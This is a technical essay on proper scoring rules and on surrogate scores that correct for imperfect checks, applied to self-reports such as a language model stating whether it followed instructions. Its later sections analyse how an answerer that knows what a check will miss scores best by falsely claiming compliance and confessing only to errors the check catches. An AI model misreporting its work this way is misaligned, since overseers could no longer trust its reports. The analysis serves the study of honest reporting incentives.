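# Proper scoring rules for self-reports when the true quantity cannot be observed

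## Scoring a report against an outcome that is observed

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a stated probability against what later happened. The rule is proper if people can expect to score at least as high by stating their real belief as by stating anything else. Proper scoring rules began in meteorology as a way to judge forecasts such as "70 per cent chance of rain". Economists now use them to elicit beliefs, forecasting tournaments use them to rank contestants, and engineers use them as loss functions to train machine-learning models.

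In all these uses, someone finds out what happened. The payer can look up whether it rained, for example. Self-reports, meaning statements by a party about its own conduct, belief or work, often can't be checked this way. Examples are an electrician's statement that the wiring behind a finished wall is up to code, and a statement by a language model (a program that writes text in reply to instructions) that its answer followed every instruction. The payer may be able to check such a statement only in part, or not at all. How much of the incentive for honesty remains depends on where the usual argument relies on the outcome, which is easiest to see when the outcome is observed.

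Suppose a client asks for a summary of a contract, under 300 words, that mentions every deadline. The answerer submits the summary with a stated probability $r$ that it complies with the request. Let $y = 1$ if it does and $y = 0$ if it doesn't. The answerer privately believes this probability is $p$, say 0.7, because one clause of the contract was hard to read. The report is truthful if $r = p$. For now, assume the client learns $y$ by comparing the summary with the contract.

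### Propriety, and three rules that have it

The client pays $S(r, y)$. An answerer who believes $p$ and reports $r$ therefore expects

$$p\,S(r,1) + (1-p)\,S(r,0).$$

The rule $S$ is proper if, for every belief $p$, no report gives a higher expected score than $r = p$. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. Strictness matters because a rule that gives every report the same score is proper, but gives nobody a reason to tell the truth.

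The idea is about seventy-five years old. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier (1950) with first asking for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and John McCarthy (1956), better known as the designer of the Lisp programming language, with the first clear statement of propriety. Three strictly proper rules dominate the literature. For a yes-or-no outcome they are:

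- the Brier or quadratic score, a loss of $(r-y)^2$, which the reporter wants to keep small;
- the logarithmic score, which pays $\ln r$ if $y = 1$ and $\ln(1-r)$ if $y = 0$;
- the spherical score, which pays $r/\sqrt{r^2+(1-r)^2}$ if $y = 1$ and $(1-r)/\sqrt{r^2+(1-r)^2}$ if $y = 0$.

Sign conventions differ, and Brier's original formula is twice the loss given here because it sums over both outcomes. Neither difference affects the incentive.

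For the Brier score the proof of truthfulness takes two lines. The loss is $(1-r)^2$ with probability $p$ and $r^2$ with probability $1-p$, so the expected loss is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = r^2 - 2pr + p = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The term $p(1-p)$ comes from the answerer's uncertainty and does not depend on the report. The term $(r-p)^2$ is zero when $r = p$ and positive otherwise. With $p = 0.7$, a truthful answerer has an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 raises the expected loss to 0.25.

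A simpler linear score, which gives $r$ if the answer complied and $1-r$ if it did not, rewards confidence in the right direction but also rewards exaggeration. Its expected value is $(1-p) + (2p-1)r$, which is linear in $r$ and therefore has its maximum at an endpoint. Anyone who thinks compliance more likely than not maximizes their expected score by reporting $r = 1$. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the same fault in forecasts of continuous quantities, where the linear score encourages forecasters to put too much probability on the values they think most likely.

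Here is what an answerer with $p = 0.7$ expects from four different reports:

| Report $r$ | Linear pay | Brier loss | Logarithmic score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.707 |
| 0.7 (truth) | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.762 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.729 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.700 |

Under the linear score, the reporter's expected score is highest when they falsely claim certainty. Under the other three rules, it is highest when they report 0.7, but the rules differ sharply in how much they penalize misreporting. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for claiming certainty and being wrong is unlimited.

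### The curve behind every proper rule

These rules are members of one large family. For yes-or-no outcomes, Gneiting and Raftery show that a scoring rule is proper exactly when there is a convex function $G$ on the interval from 0 to 1 (a curve that never bends downward) such that

$$S(r,1) = G(r) + (1-r)\,G'(r), \qquad S(r,0) = G(r) - r\,G'(r),$$

where $G'(r)$ is the slope at $r$, or any supporting slope if the curve has a corner there. The rule is strictly proper exactly when $G$ is strictly convex, with no straight stretches. One mild condition applies: the score must be finite, except that it may be minus infinity when the reporter gave zero probability to what then happened. McCarthy found the result for finitely many outcomes, Leonard Savage developed it in 1971, and Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, extended it with the tools of convex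 analysis.

The formulas are easier to understand as a graph, with belief on the horizontal axis, expected score on the vertical axis, and a convex curve that sags like a hanging chain. Reporting $r$ selects the line tangent to the curve at $r$. The line's height at the right-hand edge, where belief is 1, is the score if the answer complied, and its height at the left-hand edge, where belief is 0, is the score if it did not. An answerer with belief $p$ expects a weighted average of these two scores, which is the line's height at $p$. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so the expected score is highest when the line touches the curve at $p$, which happens when the answerer reports $p$.

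Conversely, every proper rule comes from a convex function $G$. For each possible report, the expected score is a straight line in $p$, and the truthful report's line is the highest at $p$. $G$ is the maximum of these lines, so it is convex.

For the Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, the curve is $G(p) = p^2 - p$. It is zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ and falls to −0.25 at $p = 0.5$. An answerer who reports 0.9 chooses the tangent at 0.9, where the curve has height −0.09 and slope 0.8. That tangent is −0.01 at $p = 1$ and −0.81 at $p = 0$, which are the two possible Brier scores for a report of 0.9. At $p = 0.7$, the tangent is −0.25 and the curve is −0.21.

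The vertical gap between curve and tangent is the expected payment that a reporter gives up by misreporting. Call it the honesty margin:

$$D(p,r) = G(p) - G(r) - G'(r)(p-r).$$

This expression is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far one point lies from another as judged by a convex curve. For the Brier score it is $(p-r)^2$, which is 0.04 in the example. For the logarithmic score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory, which is 0.15 for the same lie. The two figures are in different units, so they don't show that one rule is stricter overall. In any units, though, the logarithmic margin depends on the direction of the lie. Someone who believes 0.5 and reports 0.99 loses 1.61 on average, while someone who believes 0.99 and reports 0.5 loses 0.64. The Brier margin is the same in both directions. Gneiting and Raftery cite Savage's proof that for a yes-or-no outcome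 any symmetric margin has to be a function of the squared difference, so a payer who wants to penalize overclaiming and underclaiming equally has to use the Brier score or a rescaled version of it.

Under many proper rules, including the Brier score, a small lie lowers the expected score very little. With the Brier score, claiming 0.71 on a belief of 0.70 loses 0.0001, and a lie ten times as large loses a hundred times as much. Bao and Takatsu (2024), in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, study this loss under the name of surrogate regret. They prove that strict propriety is necessary and sufficient for a payer to infer from a small regret that the report is close to the truth. They also prove that, for a broad class of strictly proper rules, the distance between report and truth that a given regret allows shrinks no faster than the square root of the regret. A payer can increase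 the loss from every lie by raising the payment, but no rule in that class makes the loss from a small exaggeration proportional to its size at every belief. If the reporter gets nothing but the score, even a tiny loss is enough to make the truth the better report.

### Which changes to the payment are safe

A client who wants to pay in money can rescale the score to avoid negative fractions. Multiplying the score by a positive constant and adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, to give $a\,S(r,y) + b(y)$ with $a > 0$, doesn't change the best report. The added amount has the same expected value whatever the answerer reports, so it doesn't affect comparisons between reports, and the honesty margin is multiplied by $a$. Waghmare and Ziegel treat two rules related in this way as equivalent. For example, the client can award 100 points minus 100 times the Brier loss, so that the truth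 earns 79 points on average and the claim of 0.9 earns 75. The client can also add 50 points whenever the answer complied. This bonus gives the answerer no reason to misstate $r$, because the summary is finished and $y$ is fixed by the time the answerer reports.

Multiplying a proper score by a factor that depends on the outcome can make it improper. Suppose the client wants to discourage false assurances and doubles the Brier loss whenever the answer violates the instruction. The expected loss becomes $p(1-r)^2 + 2(1-p)r^2$, which is smallest at $r = p/(2-p)$. An answerer who believes 0.7 now does best by reporting about 0.54, so a change meant to discourage overclaiming rewards systematic underclaiming. A related problem arises in meteorology with skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement an ideal forecaster would have made on the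 same occasions. The divisor depends on the outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The client can penalize false assurance more heavily and keep the score proper by choosing an asymmetric convex curve and reading the payments off its tangents.

### What a bare yes or no reveals

Often the client asks only "did you comply?" and gets one word back. Let $A$ be what "yes" earns over "no" if the answer complied, and $B$ what "no" earns over "yes" if it did not, both positive. Saying "yes" is worthwhile when $pA > (1-p)B$, that is, when

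$$p > \frac{B}{A+B}.$$

A yes-or-no answer shows only whether the answerer's belief is above or below a cut-off set by the payments, so it is hard to interpret without knowing them. If the client pays one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, the cut-off is 0.5, and an answerer at 0.51 gives the same answer as one at 0.99. If the client wants to hear "yes" only from an answerer who is at least 90 per cent sure, $B$ has to be nine times $A$. But then an answerer who is 70 per cent sure the summary is fine will say "no", and a client who takes that as an admission of failure has misread it.

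In the drawing, this rule's curve is a V made of two straight lines that meet at the cut-off. The rule is proper because the curve is convex, but it is not strictly proper because the curve has straight stretches. If the client pays only according to which side of 0.5 the reported probability falls on, someone who believes the probability is 0.7 can report 0.6 or 1.0 without being paid less.

Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild continuity conditions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted mixture of such cut-off questions, and that the rule is strictly proper when every interval of cut-offs carries some weight. The Brier score weights all cut-offs equally. The logarithmic score gives cut-off $q$ a weight of $1/(q(1-q))$, which grows without bound near 0 and 1, so the score penalizes false certainty heavily. Suppose the client draws a cut-off $t$ at random between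 0 and 1 and reads any report $r$ above $t$ as "yes". The loss is $t$ for a false "yes" and $1-t$ for a false "no". Averaged over all values of $t$, the loss is $r^2/2$ if the answer violated the instruction and $(1-r)^2/2$ if it complied, which is half the Brier loss.

This also explains why small lies lead to only small expected losses. Claiming 0.9 on a belief of 0.7 changes the answer only at cut-offs between 0.7 and 0.9, and the expected loss at each is $t - 0.7$. A slight exaggeration changes few answers, all at cut-offs where the answerer was nearly indifferent.

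### Truthful, accurate, calibrated

Propriety concerns the match between report and belief. It is easily confused with accuracy and calibration, which compare reports with outcomes rather than beliefs. A report is accurate if it is close to what happened. A set of reports is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about seven in ten of the answers marked 0.7 did comply. Gneiting and Raftery stress that calibration is a joint property of forecasts and events.

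Truthfulness, calibration and a good score can diverge widely. Suppose two answerers each write 100 summaries, of which 60 comply. The first is sincerely overconfident and reports 0.95 every time. Its reports are truthful but poorly calibrated, with an average Brier loss of 0.3625. The second knows which 60 comply but reports 0.6 for all 100. None of its reports is truthful, yet they are perfectly calibrated and score better than the first answerer's, with an average loss of 0.24.

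The scoring rule works as intended here. The deceiver could have had a loss of zero by telling the truth, and each reporter minimizes their expected loss by reporting what they believe. But the client sees $r$ and $y$ and never $p$, so a good average score alone is not evidence of honesty, and a bad one does not prove that the reporter lied. The case for believing a report depends on the incentive the reporter faced.

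The word "belief" needs some care when applied to a trained model. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that, over a population of cases, a strictly proper rule gives its best average score exactly when each report equals the conditional probability of the outcome given the reporter's information. Bao and Takatsu point out that the cross-entropy loss common in deep learning is essentially the logarithmic score. Training on such a loss, with $y$ observed, therefore pushes the stated probability towards the rate of compliance among cases that look alike to the model. If $p$ stands for that rate, truthful and calibrated reports coincide at the optimum. The theorem describes only the optimum, and training may stop short of it.

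### What the guarantee assumes

The argument for truth-telling leans on four conditions, and it is usual to leave most of them unsaid.

The incentive to report honestly assumes that the reporter cares only about the expected score. A cautious person may report a probability closer to 0.5, where the Brier loss is 0.25 whatever happens, and someone who misunderstands the formula may misreport in either direction.

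The score must also be the only way the report affects the reporter. If a confident report wins approval too, the reporter weighs that approval against the expected score lost by exaggerating, which is close to zero when the exaggeration is small.

The reporter must not be able to influence $y$ once the scoring rule applies. Under the Brier rule, the expected score for a truthful report is highest when the probability is 0 or 1, so the rule rewards certainty of either kind. An answerer whose probability is 0.7 expects to lose 0.21, but could break the instruction on purpose, truthfully report 0, and lose nothing. The outcome-dependent bonus $b(y)$ would also stop being harmless, because it would reward conduct that the reporter can still choose.

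The payer must also observe $y$. Hendrickson and Buehler describe a reward that depends on the forecast and on a "subsequently observed value" of the quantity. If the payer cannot observe $y$, the payment can depend only on the report, as some amount $f(r)$. The report that maximizes $f$ is then the best one whether the answerer is sure of having complied or sure of having failed.

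## What can be rewarded when only an imperfect check is seen

A client who never compares the summary with the contract may still see something that depends on whether the summary complied. Suppose a junior colleague skims both documents and gives a verdict $z$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The colleague passes 40 per cent of the summaries that violate the instruction and fails 10 per cent of those that comply. These are the error rates of the check:

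$$e_0 = \Pr(z=1 \mid y=0) = 0.4, \qquad e_1 = \Pr(z=0 \mid y=1) = 0.1.$$

The client can now pay an amount $T(r,z)$ that depends on the report and the verdict. We assume for now that the client knows both error rates, and that the colleague never sees the report, because a report that could sway the verdict would create other problems. We also assume that the answerer can't predict the verdict any better than its belief about compliance allows.

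### A limit on every payment

An answerer who believes $p$ expects a pass with probability

$$q = (1-e_1)\,p + e_0(1-p) = e_0 + (1-e_0-e_1)\,p,$$

and expects to earn $q\,T(r,1) + (1-q)\,T(r,0)$ from reporting $r$. The belief affects this amount only through $q$. If two different beliefs $p$ and $p'$ lead to the same $q$, then any given report has the same expected pay under both. To reward truth strictly at $p$, the client has to make the report $p$ pay more than the report $p'$. To reward truth strictly at $p'$, the client has to make $p'$ pay more than $p$. No payment does both.

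The argument holds for any formula and any amount of money, so larger fines do not solve the problem. It also holds for a check with more than two possible results, if $q$ stands for the whole distribution of results.

With a yes-or-no verdict, different beliefs imply different values of $q$ unless $e_0 + e_1 = 1$. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, prove that the verdict is independent of the truth exactly when the error rates add up to 1. A colleague who passes nine summaries in ten without reading them has $e_0 = 0.9$ and $e_1 = 0.1$. This colleague correctly passes 90 per cent of the compliant summaries, but the verdict carries no information about compliance, so no payment based on it can make honest reporting strictly best. If the error rates add up to more than 1, a pass is evidence of a violation and a fail is evidence of compliance,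 so the client can still use the verdict.

### Several outcomes, and outcomes that seldom surface

Compliance often comes in degrees. Suppose the colleague passes 90 per cent of summaries that comply fully, 60 per cent of those with a minor lapse and 30 per cent of those with a serious one. An answerer who is certain of a minor lapse expects a pass with probability 0.6, and so does one who thinks full compliance and a serious lapse equally likely. So no payment based on this verdict can strictly reward both for telling the truth, even though the verdict is related to the degree of compliance. The client can elicit at most the answerer's probability of a pass.

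The general condition depends on the matrix of probabilities $\Pr(z \mid y)$, which has a row for each outcome $y$ and a column for each result $z$ of the check. This matrix turns a belief about outcomes into a distribution of results. The client can strictly reward truth at every belief exactly when no two beliefs lead to the same distribution. Since every row adds up to 1, this is equivalent to no row being a weighted sum of the others. The check therefore needs at least as many possible results as there are outcomes. Brendan van Rooyen and Robert Williamson, in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015), call such a matrix reconstructible.

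Even a poor check can meet the condition. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, the longer version of the 2018 paper, Liu, Wang and Chen give an example with three outcomes in which the check names the true outcome half the time and each wrong one a quarter of the time. The client can then pay three times the score for the outcome named, minus the scores for the other two, and on average this equals what the client would have paid if it had seen the truth. The condition fails if the check names each outcome a third of the time, whatever the truth, because the check is then no better than a random guess. *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (2021) gives such a case, in which labels become independent of the truth when the noise rate reaches two thirds.

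The check can also be a label that only narrows down the truth, such as "full compliance or a minor lapse". In van Rooyen and Williamson's example, the label always includes the true outcome and includes each false one with some fixed probability. The matrix is reconstructible unless that probability is 1, in which case every label lists every outcome.

The same scheme covers outcomes that are only sometimes observed. The client may discover an omitted deadline by missing it, or may never find out, so the check has a third result, "nothing seen". *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) does this for students who report their own marks on a home exam. The final grade depends on the reported mark and on either a supervised result or a separate symbol for "not verified".

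Suppose the client learns the truth with probability $a_1$ if the summary complied and $a_0$ if it did not. The two rows of the matrix are $(a_1, 0, 1-a_1)$ and $(0, a_0, 1-a_0)$, which differ unless both probabilities are zero. If the probabilities are equal, the client can pay the ordinary score when it learns the truth and nothing otherwise. This shrinks the expected score and the honesty margin by the same factor and leaves the best report unchanged, so the client doesn't need to know the probability.

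If they are unequal, the same payment rewards a biased report. With $a_1 = 0.2$ and $a_0 = 0.6$, an answerer who believes 0.7 does best by reporting

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.3} \approx 0.44.$$

Dividing each score by the probability that the outcome in question surfaces removes the bias.

That remedy isn't available if compliance is never confirmed, but the client can still reward truthful reports, because finding no violation is then weak evidence of compliance. If a quarter of violations are discovered, the client can pay $S(r,1)$ when no violation is found and $4S(r,0) - 3S(r,1)$ when one is. A violation leads to the second payment a quarter of the time and the first otherwise, so the average payment for a violation is $S(r,0)$. Tagged image collections have the same structure, since a missing tag may mean that the object is absent or that nobody tagged it.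 *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) treats missing labels as a special case of labels with errors.

### Scoring the verdict as if it were the truth

The obvious way to use the colleague's verdict is to replace $y$ with $z$ and pay $S(r,z)$. A strictly proper rule rewards an honest probability for the event the payer scores, which here is a pass. The best report is therefore $q$, the probability of passing, which in the example is $0.4 + 0.5p$.

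An answerer who thinks the summary has a 0.2 chance of complying does best by reporting 0.5. Under the Brier score, the truthful report of 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a report of 0.5. The best report is 0.4 for someone certain of a violation and 0.9 for someone certain of compliance. It matches the answerer's belief only when that belief is 0.8. The rule rewards overclaiming at lower beliefs and underclaiming at higher ones.

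Weather services face the same difficulty, because the instrument readings used to score forecasts contain errors. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) explains that a proper score compares a forecast with the distribution of the observations. On average, no forecast can score better than that distribution, so a perfect forecast of the real weather can score worse than one that also includes the instruments' errors. Meteorologists have therefore proposed corrected scores, including a class that Ferro described in 2017.

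Asking for $p$ and correcting the payment is simpler than leaving the payment alone and decoding the report. A client who knows the error rates could decode a report of 0.5 as $(0.5-0.4)/0.5 = 0.2$, but the answerer would also have to know the error rates and work out the chance of a pass.

### Correcting the payment

Liu and Chen call the corrected payment a surrogate scoring rule. Start from any strictly proper rule $S$ and look for two payments, $\varphi(r,1)$ after a pass and $\varphi(r,0)$ after a fail, that average to the right score whichever way the truth lies:

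$$(1-e_1)\,\varphi(r,1) + e_1\,\varphi(r,0) = S(r,1),$$
$$e_0\,\varphi(r,1) + (1-e_0)\,\varphi(r,0) = S(r,0).$$

Multiply the upper equation by $1-e_0$ and the lower by $e_1$, and subtract. The terms in $\varphi(r,0)$ cancel, and what multiplies $\varphi(r,1)$ is $(1-e_0)(1-e_1) - e_0e_1 = 1-e_0-e_1$. Eliminating $\varphi(r,1)$ in the same way gives the other payment. The solution is

$$\varphi(r,1) = \frac{(1-e_0)\,S(r,1) - e_1\,S(r,0)}{1-e_0-e_1}, \qquad \varphi(r,0) = \frac{(1-e_1)\,S(r,0) - e_0\,S(r,1)}{1-e_0-e_1}.$$

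With two outcomes, a solution exists whenever $e_0+e_1 \neq 1$, the same condition the limit above requires. With more than two, the client solves one such equation per outcome, and a solution exists whenever the matrix is one-to-one. If the check has more possible results than there are outcomes, the client can choose among many solutions. Frongillo and Kash, in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), characterize the proper losses for noisy sets of labels. The convex curve from the observed-outcome case appears again, with its slopes passed through an inverse of the matrix.

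For the junior colleague the payments are $1.2\,S(r,1) - 0.2\,S(r,0)$ after a pass and $1.8\,S(r,0) - 0.8\,S(r,1)$ after a fail. If the summary complied, the colleague passes it nine times in ten, and the average payment is

$$0.9\,[1.2\,S(r,1) - 0.2\,S(r,0)] + 0.1\,[1.8\,S(r,0) - 0.8\,S(r,1)] = S(r,1).$$

If it violated the instruction, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the terms in $S(r,1)$ cancel, and the average is $S(r,0)$. So whatever its belief $p$, an answerer expects the same payment as if the client saw $y$, and has the same honesty margin. It doesn't need to know the error rates, as long as it trusts that the client has them right.

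Under the Brier score, the corrected loss is $1.2(1-r)^2 - 0.2r^2 = (r-1.2)^2 - 0.24$ after a pass and $(r+0.8)^2 - 1.44$ after a fail. Apart from constants that don't affect the best report, the client scores the report against an outcome of 1.2 after a pass and −0.8 after a fail. These values lie just far enough beyond 1 and 0 to offset the verdict's errors, so the outcome averages 1 over compliant summaries and 0 over violations.

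The correction comes from machine learning, where training data often have wrong labels. Liu and Chen credit Natarajan, Dhillon, Ravikumar and Tewari, who derived the same formula in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) for training a classifier on labels with known error rates. Van Rooyen and Williamson extended the method to any reconstructible matrix. More recent work applies the idea to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) replaces the reward $z$ from an unreliable checker with $(z - e_0)/(1-e_0-e_1)$, which is 1.2 for a pass and −0.8 for a fail at the colleague's error rates. The paper's proof that the corrected reward is right on average holds only if the formula uses the true error rates, and only before the training algorithm rescales or clips the rewards.

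Correct averages come at the price of noisier payments. Subtracting one corrected payment from the other gives

$$\varphi(r,1) - \varphi(r,0) = \frac{S(r,1)-S(r,0)}{1-e_0-e_1},$$

so the gap between the payment for a pass and the payment for a fail grows as the check gets worse. The variance of the payment is $q(1-q)$ times the square of this gap, as Liu and colleagues also show. The table follows a truthful answerer with belief 0.7 under the corrected Brier rule, with $e_1$ fixed at 0.1 once the truth is hidden. For comparison, claiming 0.9 costs this answerer 0.04 on average in every row. The last column gives the number of independent reports it takes before the standard error of the average payment is as small as that.

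| What the client sees | $1-e_0-e_1$ | Standard deviation of one payment | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 | 0.18 | 21 |
| A check with $e_0 = 0.4$ | 0.5 | 0.35 | 75 |
| A check with $e_0 = 0.8$ | 0.1 | 1.35 | 1,131 |
| A check with $e_0 = 0.88$ | 0.02 | 6.16 | about 23,700 |

An answerer who cares only about the expected payment has the same incentive in all four cases. A cautious person might refuse the bottom two, and a learning system would need far more experience with those to discover which reports score best.

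### When the error rates are wrong or drift

The client has to get the error rates from somewhere. One way is to have an expert establish the truth for a batch of old summaries and count the colleague's mistakes. Another is to infer the rates from how often several reporters agree. Either way the client ends up using estimates, $\hat e_0$ and $\hat e_1$, in place of the true rates. Substituting them into the formulas shows that the answerer then faces the ordinary rule $S$ as if its belief were

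$$\tilde p = \frac{q - \hat e_0}{1-\hat e_0 - \hat e_1} = \frac{e_0 - \hat e_0 + (1-e_0-e_1)\,p}{1-\hat e_0-\hat e_1}.$$

The best report is $\tilde p$ whenever that lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the client keeps using the error rates 0.4 and 0.1 after the colleague becomes more careless and passes 60 per cent of violations. Then $\tilde p = 0.4 + 0.6p$, and an answerer certain of a violation does best by claiming a 40 per cent chance of compliance. If the colleague stops reading altogether and passes nine summaries in ten, $\tilde p$ is 1 at every belief, so under the outdated correction everyone does best by claiming full compliance.

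Even small errors in the estimated rates change the best report. A colleague who passes violations at a true rate of 40 per cent will typically pass between 35 and 45 of 100 known violations. If the client records 35 per cent, the best report for an answerer certain of a violation is 0.09 rather than 0. Liu and colleagues bound the resulting error in the score by a multiple of the error in the rates divided by $(1-e_0-e_1)^2$, so a weak check needs a larger correction and leaves less room for error in the rates.

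The error rates can drift even if the colleague never changes. Suppose that out of 100 violations, the colleague catches all 60 overlong summaries and misses all 40 omitted deadlines. An answerer who wants to pass learns to keep to the word limit and halves the number of overlong summaries. The colleague now passes 40 of the remaining 70 violations, so $e_0$ has risen from 0.40 to 0.57. Any pressure to satisfy the check removes violations the check catches and leaves those it misses, so a client who measured the error rates before applying the pressure will correct too little.

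With a yes-or-no verdict, the basic limit rules out a payment that works over a range of error rates. Suppose the client knows that $e_1$ is 0.1 but not whether $e_0$ is 0.4 or 0.5. An answerer with belief 0.40 when $e_0$ is 0.4 and an answerer with belief 0.25 when $e_0$ is 0.5 both expect a pass with probability 0.6, so no payment can strictly reward both for telling the truth. A check with more possible results sometimes allows a payment that works over a range of error rates. Frongillo and Kash point to work by Cid-Sueiro that characterizes losses that stay proper for every matrix in a known class. The outcome that surfaces equally often whether or not the summary complied is a simple case, since the payment described above works at any such frequency.

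### Tests on human answers

Liu and Chen tested surrogate scores on seven datasets of human judgements that other researchers had collected earlier. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. Liu and Chen set the correct answers aside and scored each participant against another participant's answer, using error rates estimated from the pattern of agreement. They then compared these scores with those the participants would have received against the correct answers.

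| Questions | True $e_0$, $e_1$ | Estimated $e_0$, $e_1$ | $1-e_0-e_1$, true and estimated | Mean squared error of the Brier scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals, group 1 | 0.23, 0.53 | 0.19, 0.51 | 0.24, 0.30 | 0.002 |
| State capitals, group 2 | 0.22, 0.45 | 0.22, 0.45 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.004 |
| State capitals, group 3 | 0.15, 0.49 | 0.11, 0.47 | 0.36, 0.42 | 0.006 |
| General knowledge | 0.45, 0.49 | 0.31, 0.35 | 0.06, 0.34 | 0.008 |
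| Skin lesions | 0.43, 0.29 | 0.29, 0.13 | 0.28, 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Art prices, group 1 | 0.67, 0.26 | 0.59, 0.23 | 0.07, 0.18 | 0.004 |
| Art prices, group 2 | 0.61, 0.13 | 0.57, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.30 | 0.005 |

The surrogate scores were close to the true ones. The mean squared errors correspond to typical errors of about 0.04 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also detected that, in both groups judging art, participants were wrong more often than right about one of the two kinds of item. Liu and Chen also report that the surrogate scores were close to the true Brier scores in a forecasting contest with more than 1,000 participants and over 100 geopolitical events.

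The estimated error rates are less reassuring, because in six of the seven datasets they made the check look more reliable than it was. For general knowledge, the answers were almost worthless as a check, with $1-e_0-e_1$ equal to 0.06, but the estimate was 0.34. With these figures, the formula for $\tilde p$ implies that a participant paid by the surrogate rule would have done best to report between 0.41 and 0.59, whatever they believed. The average scores in this dataset were still accurate to within about 0.09, so scores can track accuracy fairly well even under a rule that gives participants almost no reason to report honestly.

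Liu and colleagues extended the tests to 14 datasets, adding four from the Good Judgment Project and three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, two large forecasting tournaments. Across all 14, the surrogate Brier losses rose by 0.74 for each unit of true loss and were about 20 per cent too low, which made the forecasters look more accurate than they were. The correlation between surrogate and true scores was above 0.8 in nine of the 14 datasets under each of three scoring rules. Of the forecasters in the top tenth by surrogate score, 40 per cent were also in the top tenth by true score. When they cut the data to four or five answers per question, the correlations weakened but stayed above 0.5 in more than half of the datasets.

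One likely cause of the flattering scores is that people tend to make the same mistakes. If the same headline misleads both the forecaster and the person who supplies the reference answer, the forecaster's error will match the reference answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold strictly in real data.

All these tests check whether surrogate scores measure accuracy. Liu and his co-authors calculated the scores afterwards, from answers that people had given for other reasons, so the results don't show whether people report more honestly when their pay depends on such a score. The participants also answered questions about the outside world, not about their own work.

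### When the answerer knows what the check will miss

The assumption that the answerer can't foresee the verdict is hardest to satisfy when the answerer is reporting on their own work. The theorem in Liu and colleagues' version explicitly requires the verdict and the answerer's private information to be independent, given the truth. Once we know whether the summary complied, anything else the answerer knows must not help predict whether the colleague will pass it.

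The corresponding assumption is often reasonable in machine learning, since the image doesn't affect which labeller will be careless. It is also plausible for a forecaster who knows nothing about how officials will record the event. But an answerer who has written a summary knows where it is weak. Suppose the contract has a scanned annex that the colleague never opens. The answerer skipped it too, and later realizes that it contains a deadline. The answerer now knows that the summary violates the instruction and that it will pass the colleague's check.

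When the check is certain to pass, the client scores the report against 1.2 under the corrected Brier rule. The closest permitted report is 1, which claims full compliance and gives a loss of −0.2. The truthful report of 0 gives a loss of 1.2. If the score is 100 points minus 100 times the loss, the false report earns 120 points and the truthful one earns −20.

The formula for $\tilde p$ covers intermediate cases as well, with $q$ now standing for the chance of a pass given everything the answerer knows. At the colleague's average error rates the best report is $(q-0.4)/0.5$, cut off at 0 and 1:

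| What the answerer knows | Chance of a pass | Truthful report | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| It violated the instruction, and nothing about the check | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| It violated the instruction, and the colleague always catches this | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It violated the instruction, and the colleague usually misses this | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 |
| It violated the instruction, and the colleague always misses this | 1 | 0 | 1 |
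| It complied, and nothing about the check | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| It complied, but the colleague will wrongly fail it | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows the opposite problem. An answerer who knows that the colleague will misread a good summary scores best by confessing to a violation that never happened.

Choosing another scoring rule doesn't help, and the logarithmic rule makes the problem worse. After a pass, its corrected payment is $1.2\ln r - 0.2\ln(1-r)$, which grows without limit as $r$ approaches 1. The risk of an equally unlimited loss after a fail normally deters extreme reports, but an answerer who is sure of passing can earn any amount by reporting $r$ close enough to 1.

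No other payment based on the report and this verdict can fix the problem. One answerer may know that the summary complied with the instruction and will pass, while another knows that it violated the instruction and will pass. Both are certain of the same verdict, so by the basic limit, no payment can strictly reward both for telling the truth. For these two answerers, the verdict is no more useful than having no check, even if it is informative on average and its overall error rates are stable and accurately measured.

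This severely limits what confessions can reveal. In the earlier example, the colleague catches every overlong summary and misses every omitted deadline. Suppose the answerer always knows what it did wrong. Sixty per cent of violations are overlong summaries, so the client's estimate of 0.4 for $e_0$ is correct. An answerer who maximizes its expected payment still admits every overlong summary and denies every omitted deadline, so the client receives confessions only for violations that the colleague would have reported anyway.

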